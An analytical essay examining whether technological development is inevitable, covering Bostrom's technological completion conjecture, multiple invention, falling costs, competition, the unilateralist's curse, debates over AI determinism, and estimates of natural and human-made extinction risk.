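# Can technological development be stopped, and does its path matter if it cannot?

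## The claim and what it assumes

Technological inevitability is the idea that any technology that can exist will eventually exist, whatever people do to prevent it. Writers on the long-term future commonly hold a conditional version, that technology will keep advancing unless humanity dies out or deliberately agrees to stop. They often add that the path still matters, meaning which technologies come first, how fast they arrive, who controls them and what safeguards they have. If technological inevitability is true, a campaign to permanently prevent a dangerous technology will fail, and the campaigners would do more good by working on safeguards or on the order in which technologies arrive. If it is false, people who believe it may give up on a prohibition that would have worked.

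Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. If development efforts continue, humanity eventually obtains all the important basic capabilities that technology can provide.
2. Development efforts end only through extinction or through coordination (several actors limiting what they do on the understanding that the others will too).
3. So, without extinction or coordination, the capabilities will come.
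4. What they lead to depends on the path by which they come.
5. So the path matters.

Step 3 follows logically from steps 1 and 2, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. Step 5 depends on the usually unstated assumption that some of the outcomes are better than others and that the difference lasts long enough to matter.

### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave step 1 its standard form and its name, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009; circulated in draft in 2007). He conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic ...".

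A basic capability is something a civilization can do with technology, whether or not it chooses to. Crossing an ocean by air is a basic capability, and a particular model of airliner is only one way of having it. Bostrom calls a technology possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He uses "technology" broadly, to include language and double-entry bookkeeping as well as tractors and machine guns.

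The words "important" and "basic" are easy to drop, but the claim is much harder to defend without them. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a wiki entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, extends it to "all technological capabilities allowed by the laws of physics". If that includes the capability to make each particular machine, the claim is almost certainly false. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while any civilization has finite matter and time. With ten kinds of part and a hundred parts in a row, there are already 10¹⁰⁰ arrangements, against roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever build most of them. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting because he cares whether an advanced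 civilization has all the *significant* capabilities, or could get a missing one if somebody wanted it. Counting capabilities it could get makes the conjecture quite a bit easier to satisfy, since a society that has never cloned a person would pass if it could do so after a few years of trying.

Bostrom supports the claim by arguing that neglecting a capability only delays it. Funders can bring some capabilities forward by favouring them. The neglected ones come later, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding has made the direct route so easy that it takes only a tiny effort. He compares research effort to sand poured into a large but finite box. Where the sand is poured determines where the piles rise first, but if the pouring continues, the whole box fills.

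The comparison assumes that the sand doesn't run out. If worldwide research effort halved every century, it would never reach zero, but the total would be only twice the first century's effort (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2), and much of the box might stay empty. Bostrom's condition presumably includes the word "effectively" to rule out this kind of decline. But then the condition is that enough development continues for long enough, and nobody knows how much is enough.

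Sandberg says the conjecture in a sense denies path dependency, the dependence of a later state on earlier events that may have been small or accidental. The conjecture is still consistent with step 4, which makes the outcome depend on the path, because a civilization might end up with the same capabilities on every path while what happens to it still depends on the path taken. Bostrom likewise says that the results of obtaining all these capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, the social, legal and cultural frameworks around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance.

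Obtaining a capability also doesn't mean using it in a particular way, or at all. The United States has been able to dig harbours with nuclear explosives since the early 1960s, which was one of the ideas behind its Project Plowshare, but it has never done so. The conjecture is compatible with many capabilities never being used. It does rule out people remaining permanently unable to obtain a capability, and that inability may be the only protection against a technology that one careless person could use to kill millions.

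### Where it could fail

The conjecture is not a tautology, and Bostrom describes two ways in which it could be false.

Some important capability might depend on a technology that physics permits but that people could never build, however long they worked on it. A long series of hard but feasible steps would only delay the technology, and the conjecture has no deadline. Elsewhere in the essay, Bostrom describes the sort of difficulty that would block it permanently: enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors, which engineers could neither develop by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. He thinks it unlikely that such barriers block *every* technology that could radically change the human condition (he names biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence). That seems right, but step 1 needs a stronger result, because the conjecture covers all important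 capabilities and a single one behind such a barrier would falsify it.

The conjecture would also be false if people never developed the only technology that could provide some important capability, even though they could have and research continued in other fields. This case matters to anyone who wants to ban one technology and keep the rest. For example, a permanent, worldwide and fully effective ban on human reproductive cloning would leave physics, medicine and computing to carry on, so development efforts would not have ceased in Bostrom's sense. If cloning counts as an important capability, the ban would be a counterexample to the conjecture. Anyone who accepts the conjecture as strictly true has therefore already assumed that no such ban can last, and cannot use the conjecture to argue for that. The argument has to rest on other facts, such as incentives, rivalry or the difficulty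 of enforcement. Bostrom writes that someone might find the underlying idea plausible without believing that the conjecture is strictly true, and might look for the exceptions.

The conjecture could also be true while its antecedent (the "if" part) is false. Scientific and technological work might effectively cease before it is complete. In that case, nothing follows from the conjecture about which capabilities humanity obtains.

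Technology might itself be what makes the antecedent false. Sandberg's worry is that the important capabilities include some that could end the world. He considers it luck that nuclear weapons need rare substances and expensive facilities, since nobody could have ruled out in advance a chain reaction from household ingredients. A civilization that reaches a capability like that early, and handles it badly, will not be around to obtain the others. So the order of development could affect which capabilities humanity ever gets, as well as what they lead to. Sandberg draws the conclusion that there is good reason to try, by coordinated activity, to prevent the conjecture from coming true. (He is not optimistic about the attempt.)

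### Four families of futures

Step 2 is about how development efforts could end. Bostrom's own survey covers more possibilities than the argument others have built on his conjecture. He sorts humanity's possible futures into four families.

In *extinction*, the species dies out and leaves no successor. (Bostrom discusses a humanity that evolves into something else separately.)

In *recurrent collapse*, global civilization falls, rebuilds and falls again, indefinitely. This would be new, since every historical collapse has been local, and other advanced societies survived to carry on. It would also need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization that arises, but never strong enough to kill everyone. Bostrom argues that the pattern becomes less likely over longer periods, because each cycle brings some chance of escape, upwards or downwards. If that chance were a steady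 5% per cycle, the probability that the pattern would last a hundred cycles would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Escape is certain in the long run only if the chance per cycle does not shrink towards zero too quickly.

In a *plateau*, technological capability levels off permanently, near its present level or somewhat higher, but before it fundamentally changes the human condition. Bostrom finds a permanent stop at today's level implausible, given how fast things have been changing, and a higher plateau only somewhat less implausible.

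He uses *posthumanity* to mean a condition that passes at least one of several very high thresholds, such as a population of more than a trillion or a life expectancy above 500 years. Despite the name, it does not require altering human biology. Growth could lead to it gradually or abruptly.

The claim that development ends only through extinction or coordination is too narrow, because this list also includes a collapse from which the survivors never return to technological growth. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse of this kind, but an improbable possibility still belongs on the list. Recurrent collapse fits the argument even less well. Each new civilization starts developing technology again, so development never stops for good, but none gets beyond a certain level. Whether that makes the conjecture's antecedent false or the conjecture itself false depends on how one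 reads "effectively cease", which Bostrom does not settle in his essay.

Coordination is one of several possible causes in the plateau scenarios. Humanity might "decide" to stop, and Bostrom puts the word in quotation marks because institutions or attitudes could block further development unintentionally. Social organization might also become too complex to sustain further growth. Step 2 does not cover this sort of stagnation, in which development fades out without extinction or an agreement to stop.

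Even the word "coordination" has to be read broadly. In a shorter essay, also published in 2009 and also titled *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom observes that when one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. This is good reason to think that one country's withdrawal does not end development. But he also imagines a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the top, which would have no outside competitor and might, with new surveillance technology, be safe from revolt as well. Such an order could stop development by command. It might have been created by treaty or by conquest, and if by conquest, it would be odd to say that humanity had agreed to stop.

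A simple repair is to say that development efforts end only through extinction, permanent or endlessly repeated collapse, stagnation, or coordination, which includes an imposed world authority. This weakens step 3 to the claim that the capabilities will come if *none* of these happens. Anyone who claims that they will come has to show that each is unlikely.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it will come eventually, come soon, or come in the form they have in mind. Bostrom's conjecture supports only the first of these claims.

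Human flight shows that a prediction can be right about whether a technology will arrive but wrong about when. When Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines in the late fifteenth century, anyone who said that people would eventually fly would have been right, but anyone who expected it soon would have been wrong by centuries. In 1714, according to Sandberg, Emanuel Swedenborg pointed out that heavier-than-air machines would need a motor with enough force for its weight, and no such motor existed. By the end of the nineteenth century, people had come to treat human flight as "the standard of impossibility", as Wilbur Wright recalled in a legal deposition reproduced in Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*. On Christmas Eve 1897, *The Washington Post* stated as fact that man can't fly, according to *A Legacy of Greatness*, a history page from the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wright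 also misjudged the timing. In a 1908 speech quoted in Great Aviation Quotes, he admitted telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903.

People had already left the ground in 1783, in hot-air balloons, which look nothing like the flapping wings Leonardo had drawn. So when humanity achieved "flight" depends on how one describes the capability. In *Convergence*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) generalizes this, arguing that the more abstractly an invention is described, the more inevitable it is. He thinks the electric incandescent light bulb was bound to come in roughly the era it did, and cites a history that lists 23 inventors of such bulbs before Edison. But the specific design, a coil of tungsten in an oval vacuum bulb, was not inevitable. Kelly's rule supports the conjecture, which concerns capabilities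 described abstractly, but it also limits how useful the conjecture is. Many of the things people care about in a technology, such as who controls it or how easily it goes wrong, depend on its form.

People rarely distinguish the three meanings in public argument. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf quotes Andy Grove, then chairman of the chip maker Intel, in 1998: "Whatever can be done, will be done." Grove added that stopping technological change was not an option. His claim is Bostrom's conjecture without the "if" or the restriction to important capabilities. The AI start-up Mechanize defends a similarly strong determinism today. Karpf's main example is human cloning. In February 2001 a *WIRED* cover story announced that someone would clone a human within twelve months, and a company president interviewed for the story thought it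 had probably happened already. It had still not happened when Karpf wrote in 2024. He concludes that inevitability is a rhetorical device for changing the question from "if" to "when", which spares those who use it from having to show that the technology is desirable.

The cloning case refutes the conjecture if it means "soon", but is hardly any evidence against it if it means "eventually", since a quarter of a century is very short on the timescale Bostrom has in mind. The lack of a deadline weakens the conjecture as much as it defends it, because no delay can then count against it, even if there were still no clone in the year 3000. The support for the conjecture comes from the general pattern of accumulating technology and the argument that neglected routes get easier.

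### The long run and the next few decades

Bostrom asks people who doubt that some technology will ever arrive whether they doubt its feasibility or only its timing: "Not even in 50 years? 200 years? 10,000 years?" He considers extinction over a hundred thousand years, and he wants any explanation of a permanent plateau to hold for tens of thousands of years and beyond. He defends forecasts on this scale by comparing humanity to a traveller whose position after one hour may be very hard to predict, but who will predictably be at her destination after five.

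The debate about artificial intelligence is about the coming years and decades. Karpf cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has repeatedly presented human-level general AI as a near certainty and argued that if his company does not build it, someone else will. The people who disagree with Altman mostly want to know what will happen in that period and what governments and companies should do. The conjecture does not help either side answer these questions, because it is consistent both with such AI arriving next year and with a treaty that prevents it for two centuries and then breaks down. Two centuries would be negligible in Bostrom's long run, but they would be long enough for several generations to live and die without the technology, and for researchers to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, a strategy Bostrom calls differential technological development.

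## Why development continues without anyone deciding that it should

Hardly anyone who develops a technology is trying to develop every important one. Chemists want cheaper metals, firms want to keep their customers, and generals want to avoid losing the next war. For Bostrom's conjecture to be true, these separate aims must together lead people to develop nearly all the important capabilities. Writers have proposed four reasons why they might. Inventions tend to appear soon after their prerequisites exist, general progress makes neglected projects cheap, groups that go without a useful technology lose out to competitors, and in a large enough group somebody will go ahead whatever the others think. These mechanisms give unequal support to the claims that a technology will come eventually, that it will come soon, and that it will take a particular form.

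### Inventions follow their prerequisites

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place, and cites three cases of near-simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the electrolytic process that the world's smelters now use to make aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his that April. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed notice that Gray meant to apply for a patent on an almost identical design.

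Robert K. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that cases of scientists independently making the same discovery suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 such cases in 1922, and Merton had more than 260 by 1961, according to Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*. In a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which would make a discovery made only once the exception that needs explaining. Many of the eighteenth-century chemist Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and other scientists made them again, so those discoveries, at least,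 did not depend on any one person.

Barnett and colleagues rely on Merton's first condition and say little about the second, which matters more to anyone who hopes to stop a technology. Hall and Héroult were both working on a problem that chemists already cared about, and they could draw on much the same published chemistry. Merton stresses that scientists who have never met respond to the same social and intellectual forces. Twin discoveries are therefore good evidence that a connected scientific community will solve a problem it is interested in, but much weaker evidence about a society that has turned its attention elsewhere.

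A list of twin discoveries also can't show how common they are, because nobody compiled the discoveries that had no twin. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates of the rate, most of them low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were on average halfway through, that implies about 2.5% per project. Structural biologists submit almost every protein structure they work out to a common data bank, and between 1999 and 2017, more than one team worked independently on the same protein or a close relative in about 2.9% of cases. For US patents, official proceedings over who invented something first suggest a rate of only about 0.02%.

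Clancy then considers what happens if the first person drops the idea. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it in any given year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54–67%. The idea is therefore more likely than not to stay unpublished for two decades, but over Bostrom's longer timescales it would probably be published. At 2.5% a year, the chance that it is still missing after 200 years is about 0.6%. At 0.1% a year, that chance would be 82%, falling to 37% after a thousand years and almost zero after ten thousand.

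This assumes a constant rate, which nobody has established. Clancy points out that the chance of discovery might rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other things. If it falls fast enough, researchers may never find the idea. The averages also mix important ideas with trivial ones. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big and uncommon for the rest. That fits a conjecture about *important* capabilities, but it would also follow from Merton's second condition, since ideas that people expect to be big attract more researchers.

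Periods when scientists lost touch with each other are a better test of how much attention matters. In the First World War, the share of citations to the enemy side's papers fell by 85%, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the much longer Cold War separation, Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up fields of mathematics in Moscow in which Americans did far less work than the size of their profession would suggest. In 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told *The New York Times* that nobody in America had been able to help him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, while Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

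Some inventions appear long after they become feasible. Sandberg calls these "sleeping beauties" and gives the example of the semaphore system for sending messages over long distances. Charles Babbage began designing mechanical calculators in the 1820s, but engineers didn't complete most of one until 1991, although the machining of Babbage's day would probably have been good enough. So an invention can't appear before its prerequisites exist, but their existence only loosely limits how late it can appear.

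It also leaves open who will own the result. Western Union held the rights to Gray's telephone, and its legal fight with Bell's company cost millions of dollars and ended in Bell's favour in 1879, as Potter recounts in a passage reproduced on the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). The telephone was coming in 1876 whichever lawyer reached the patent office first, but the order of the filings helped determine which company controlled it.

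### Neglected projects get cheaper

Bostrom expects general progress to make even neglected projects easier to complete, and the effect can be large. Suppose a project would cost a billion dollars today, and the cost halves every two years. After 20 years it would cost about a million dollars, which thousands of organizations could afford. After 40 years it would cost about a thousand dollars, which a hobbyist could afford. Preventing the project would at first require a few governments and large companies to hold back, but after 40 years it would require much of the world's population to do so.

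The people who bring down the cost of a project need not have any interest in it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives neural networks as an example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. The ideas behind training them by gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors) had little impact at first because computation was too expensive. Once it was cheap, any PhD student could experiment, and someone was likely to find the breakthrough before long. Dafoe concludes that some breakthroughs are close to inevitable within a certain window of time. Barnett and colleagues make a similar point about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from the chip maker NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power for such a model became available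 only around 2020.

This is probably the best reason to expect the technology to arrive eventually, because it holds even if few people want it. It also explains why a ban on a single project tends to get harder to maintain. If chip makers keep improving their chips for other customers, the banned project gets cheaper every year.

But a project gets cheaper as a by-product of other work only if its expensive inputs have other uses. Sandberg notes that the facilities for refining nuclear material are not suitable for other purposes, so most of the world's engineers have done little to make a bomb cheaper by accident. Some projects also have a minimum duration, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for ten years, however cheap the drug is to make. And even a thousand-dollar project may remain undone indefinitely if nobody wants the result. Sandberg's broader version of the conjecture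 covers such a project only because it includes the words "or could if it wanted to".

If costs are falling, a long delay needs an explanation, but we can't predict a particular date without knowing how fast the relevant costs will fall. All we can infer about the technology's form is that it will eventually be cheap to build, and so hard to confine to a few owners.

### Competition rewards what works

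Dafoe's own explanation for the persistence of development is rivalry. He developed it in academic work on technological determinism, a label that covers several quite different ideas, which he separates as follows:

- *Technological politics*: people pursue political goals through design. The straight boulevards of Paris made it easier for cavalry to reach rioters.
- *Technological momentum*: a system that people have already built is expensive to abandon. A city that has spread out for cars can't easily become one for pedestrians.
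- *Unintended consequences*: neither human choice nor any deeper structure settles where technology leads, and society drifts from one surprise to the next.
- *Autonomous technology*: technology itself is a driving force. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul described people as serving it or as choosing under its pressure.

Later scholars objected to the last idea, arguing that a close look at any episode shows only people making decisions. Dafoe accepts this but thinks the large-scale patterns still need explaining, such as why archaeologists find simpler societies the deeper they dig. He compares the dispute to a study of waves in which some researchers watch the wind and others throw stones into the water. Both groups can explain the ripples, but neither can explain the tides, and they would be wrong to dismiss a colleague who has noticed that the tides follow the Moon.

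In Dafoe's account, military and economic competition drives technological development. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if another group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed, the rest have to adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Over time, the technologies that work spread, even if most of the people involved would have preferred to live without them. Groups can also anticipate a defeat and adopt a technology before it happens, which Dafoe compares to testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building plane after plane and watching them crash.

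Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Matchlock guns remained in use throughout the period, so Dafoe goes too far when he says Japan lost the technology altogether, but the country did fall a long way behind Europe in weapons and industry. This had no serious consequences for roughly two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years the old regime had fallen, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

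The historian Thomas Hughes gives a milder example. Britain long kept separate local electricity systems, which arguably suited its tradition of local government. It moved towards a national grid when war made the extra cost of running them excessive.

Both cases show that the pressure works but can take a long time. Japan was an island and hard to invade. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, suggests that a society on the Asian steppe would not have had nearly so much freedom. The strength of this pressure depends on how large an advantage the technology gives, how quickly it gives it, and how exposed the laggard is to its rivals. It also requires rivals, and the singleton that Bostrom imagines would have none. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. He adds that findings depend on the scale of analysis. Studies of individual decisions tend to find choice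 and accident, while studies of centuries tend to find constraint, and both can be right about what they measure.

The Japanese case is weak evidence for the completion conjecture because Perry's steamships already existed. Selection explains very well why a working technology spreads, but it can't by itself explain why anyone builds the first example, because a technology that nobody has gives nobody an advantage. People build the first one because they expect an advantage and fear that a rival will get there first, and these expectations can be wrong or can change. If two states are racing only because each believes that the other is, reliable evidence that the other has stopped would remove much of the reason to race, though such evidence would not have helped Japan in 1853, when the steamships had already been built.

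Unlike falling costs, competition has some influence on the form a technology takes. It determines the features that help a technology win, such as a gun's range, and leaves the rest to custom and choice. It does not necessarily favour what is good for people. Dafoe mentions evidence that the median person's health and welfare declined after the adoption of agriculture, which spread anyway.

### When one actor is enough

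Some projects need only one willing actor. Suppose *n* actors could each carry out such a project alone, and each independently goes ahead with probability *p*. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5%, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40% with 10 actors and 92% with 50.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even if nobody is selfish or reckless. Each actor in their model wants to go ahead only if the project would be good for everyone, but has to rely on an estimate, which is the project's true value *V*\* plus a random error. If *V*\* is negative, an actor goes ahead by mistake when the error makes the estimate positive. This has probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability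 that the error is no greater than *x*. If errors follow a standard normal distribution and the project's value is −1, a lone actor makes the mistake 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does is about 50% with four actors and 58% with five. The risk rises even though the actors are unbiased on average, because the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

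One of the paper's examples is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He decided to tell no one, and others who had noticed may have done the same. When war broke out, he changed his mind because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British project. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. Rotblat was trying to act for the common good, as in the model, but rivalry changed his judgement, so the two mechanisms can reinforce each other.

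These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the actors judge separately. If the five actors considering the project worth −1 pool their evidence and act on the average of their estimates, the chance of a mistake drops from 58% to about 1%, because independent errors largely cancel. A majority vote lowers it to about 3%. Actors who cannot communicate can still reduce the risk by requiring a margin of safety. Under one set of assumptions in the paper, each of four actors should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at more than +1, which cuts the risk for a project worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. Sharing information does not always solve the problem, because people who have seen all the same evidence may still disagree, and sometimes, as with Rotblat, the information itself is dangerous.

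Correlated errors also weaken the curse. If all 50 actors read the same reports and make exactly the same mistakes, they behave like a single actor, and the 92% falls back to 5%. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.5 between any two actors, the figure is about 47%. However, when actors with correlated errors do go wrong, many of them go wrong together. A footnote in an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes another exception. If there is a limit to how wrong anyone can be, and a project is so bad that even the largest possible error could not make it look worthwhile, nobody will undertake it, however many actors there are. This exception applies to obviously terrible projects, provided that everyone who could carry them out is sane and well-meaning.

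The essay title *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* expresses a common objection to curbing unilateral action, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. The objection doesn't make the formula less relevant to whether a technology will arrive.

The formula applies most strongly to things that one person or small group can finish, such as publishing a design or releasing an organism. It applies much less to a project that needs a whole industry, where *n* may be three or four. But falling costs raise *n*. At *p* = 5%, going from three capable actors to 50 raises the chance that someone acts from 14% to 92%. The technology also arrives when the most eager actor is ready, not when the typical one is. If actors hold back because of the danger, the one who goes first is likely to be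 the one who worries least about it, and may well build in the fewest safeguards.

### Whether the order and form are fixed too

All of this is compatible with considerable freedom in how technology develops. Barnett and colleagues deny most of that freedom, arguing that technologies will arrive in "roughly the same order" and take much the same form whatever people now choose. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but cannot keep from reaching the bottom. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and their essay ends by advertising software engineering jobs there. They have an obvious interest in their conclusion, which includes advice to speed up automation, but their case for determinism is the strongest current one and deserves an answer on its merits.

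Besides simultaneous invention, their main evidence is convergence between societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had been separate from his for over 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities on a rectangular grid, money, monumental stone buildings, standing armies and bureaucracies to collect taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem. They find the same pattern in evolution, where vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) separately evolved camera-like eyes.

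Barnett and colleagues then apply this to AI. They think AI tools that assist workers without replacing them, which some people hope for, will lose out to autonomous systems, because a tool still needs a person to use it. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, whereas a thousand autonomous robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect this advantage to be so large that refusing it would put any country too far behind. They treat nuclear weapons as the relevant precedent, and human cloning as too recent a counterexample to count for much.

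The Aztec comparison is good evidence that societies converge on broad capabilities, since the two societies couldn't have copied each other, but it is poor evidence that they develop them in a fixed order. Mesoamericans had a zero but never smelted iron, while Europeans smelted iron for about two thousand years before they adopted zero. Vertebrate and octopus eyes also differ in form. The vertebrate optic nerve passes through the retina and leaves a blind spot, which octopuses don't have.

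The essay also accepts that people can delay particular technologies, which is in tension with its claim that technologies arrive in "roughly the same order". If a society can hold one technology back by 30 years while the others carry on, it has changed the order. "Roughly" could allow for short delays, but then it also allows for most of what people who want to influence the order hope to do. Sandberg reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks the order is highly contingent because many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other.

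The case that AI will take the form of autonomous agents is stronger because it rests on competition rather than on coincidences between inventors. If agents are much cheaper and more capable than a person with a tool, buyers will want them. But this settles only one feature of the technology. Robots can clean a thousand rooms whether one company or a thousand households own them, and whether or not they have a reliable off switch.

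A different reply is that history depends on small events and individual people. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, nuclear war might have followed. If history contains many such moments, their effects could compound until two initially similar worlds had little in common.

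Petrov's decision is strong evidence that one person can affect whether civilization survives to develop anything, but weaker evidence about the route technology takes if civilization does survive. Small disturbances add up only if nothing corrects them, and the mechanisms above all correct them: another inventor fills the gap, the cost falls, or a rival adopts what works. Movable type is a better example here because two societies got very different results from the same capability. A Chinese printer invented it about four centuries before Gutenberg, but it transformed Europe far more than it had transformed China, partly because a European printer needed a few dozen letters and a Chinese printer needed thousands of characters.

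Keller, who calls himself a technodeterminist, accepts much of Mechanize's picture but rejects the conclusion. In *Water Above the Ocean*, he points out that although water runs downhill, a lot of it is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish have kept to their way of life despite every modern incentive to change. He argues more convincingly that the path matters even if the destination is fixed. Britain was always going to lose its empire, he thinks, but the United States left quickly, Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully, and in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. These countries still differ as a result. Faster change also gives a society less time to prepare, so people who speed it up are responsible for that even if the change was coming anyway.

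Most scholars of technology and society reject determinism outright. They hold that people's interests and values shape technologies, and that other designs could have won, a view known as social construction. Early bicycle designers, for instance, had several competing ideas of what a bicycle should be. Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, apply this view to AI. They argue that determinism suits those who have gained power and wealth from technology, because it makes their choices look inevitable, and that people can rebuild the technologies they have made. Their examples include artists who turned an industrial robot arm into a playmate for cats, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model whose makers put efficiency and access ahead of scale.

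Tudge and Schmitt define determinism as the belief that technology alone shapes society. Someone could reject that belief and still think that every important capability will arrive, so the scholarly consensus they cite against determinism doesn't refute Bostrom's conjecture. Their examples do count against the claim that the form a technology takes is fixed. But in DeepSeek's case, a second group in another country also reached similar capabilities at lower cost, as falling costs and competition would lead one to expect.

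## How development could end without an agreement: extinction, collapse and stagnation

Falling costs and rivalry drive technological development only while somebody is there to do the research. Development could end without any agreement if humanity died out, if the survivors of a catastrophe never rebuilt industrial civilization, or if the world gradually ran short of researchers. Nobody knows how long it would take to obtain every important capability, but the longer it takes, the more these possibilities matter, because a risk that is negligible over 50 years can be close to a certainty over 10,000.

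### Natural extinction

The risk of human extinction from natural causes can't be estimated by counting past cases, because there are none, and adding up the known hazards would leave out any undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by starting from how long humans have survived. They assumed that natural causes have a constant chance *μ* of wiping out the species each year, which makes the chance of surviving *t* years e^(−*μt*). They then asked how large *μ* could be before our survival to date would have been extremely unlikely.

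*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate *μ* were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so a higher rate is unlikely but can't be ruled out. Applying the same 10% threshold to the two million years since the genus *Homo* originated gives a rate of 1 in 870,000. These are all upper bounds, and the true rate could be well below them.

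These bounds may suffer from survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can date its own fossils, so we might find a long record even if the world had been very dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, most of the few species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so unusually fast, and would therefore find a short record. In their simplest model, a single chance event makes a species capable of science, and the bias changes the bounds by less than a factor of two however rare that event is. The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to appear. They find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe.

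The fossil record also fits the bounds. Estimates of the extinction rate for mammals go up to about 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or a 1 in 560,000 chance per species each year. The median hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 970,000 years, after a correction for gaps in the fossils.

A natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year amounts to about 0.1% over 1,000 years and 11% over the 100,000 years that Bostrom considers. So natural hazards give little reason to expect development to end within the next few thousand years, though they may matter if completing it takes much longer.

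The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined since our ancestors faced them, so it leaves out nuclear war. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk in that one year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound. The bound also doesn't account for how natural hazards might interact with the fragilities of modern civilization. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) attributes this caution to the risk researcher Seth Baum.

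### Human-made extinction

In the best-known estimate of the total risk, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six (*The Precipice*, 2020). An existential catastrophe is either extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so the estimate includes collapses from which humanity never recovers and some dystopias in which everyone survives. Ord attributed most of the risk to AI (1 in 10) and engineered pandemics (1 in 30).

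The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked more people and got lower figures. From June to October 2022, experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

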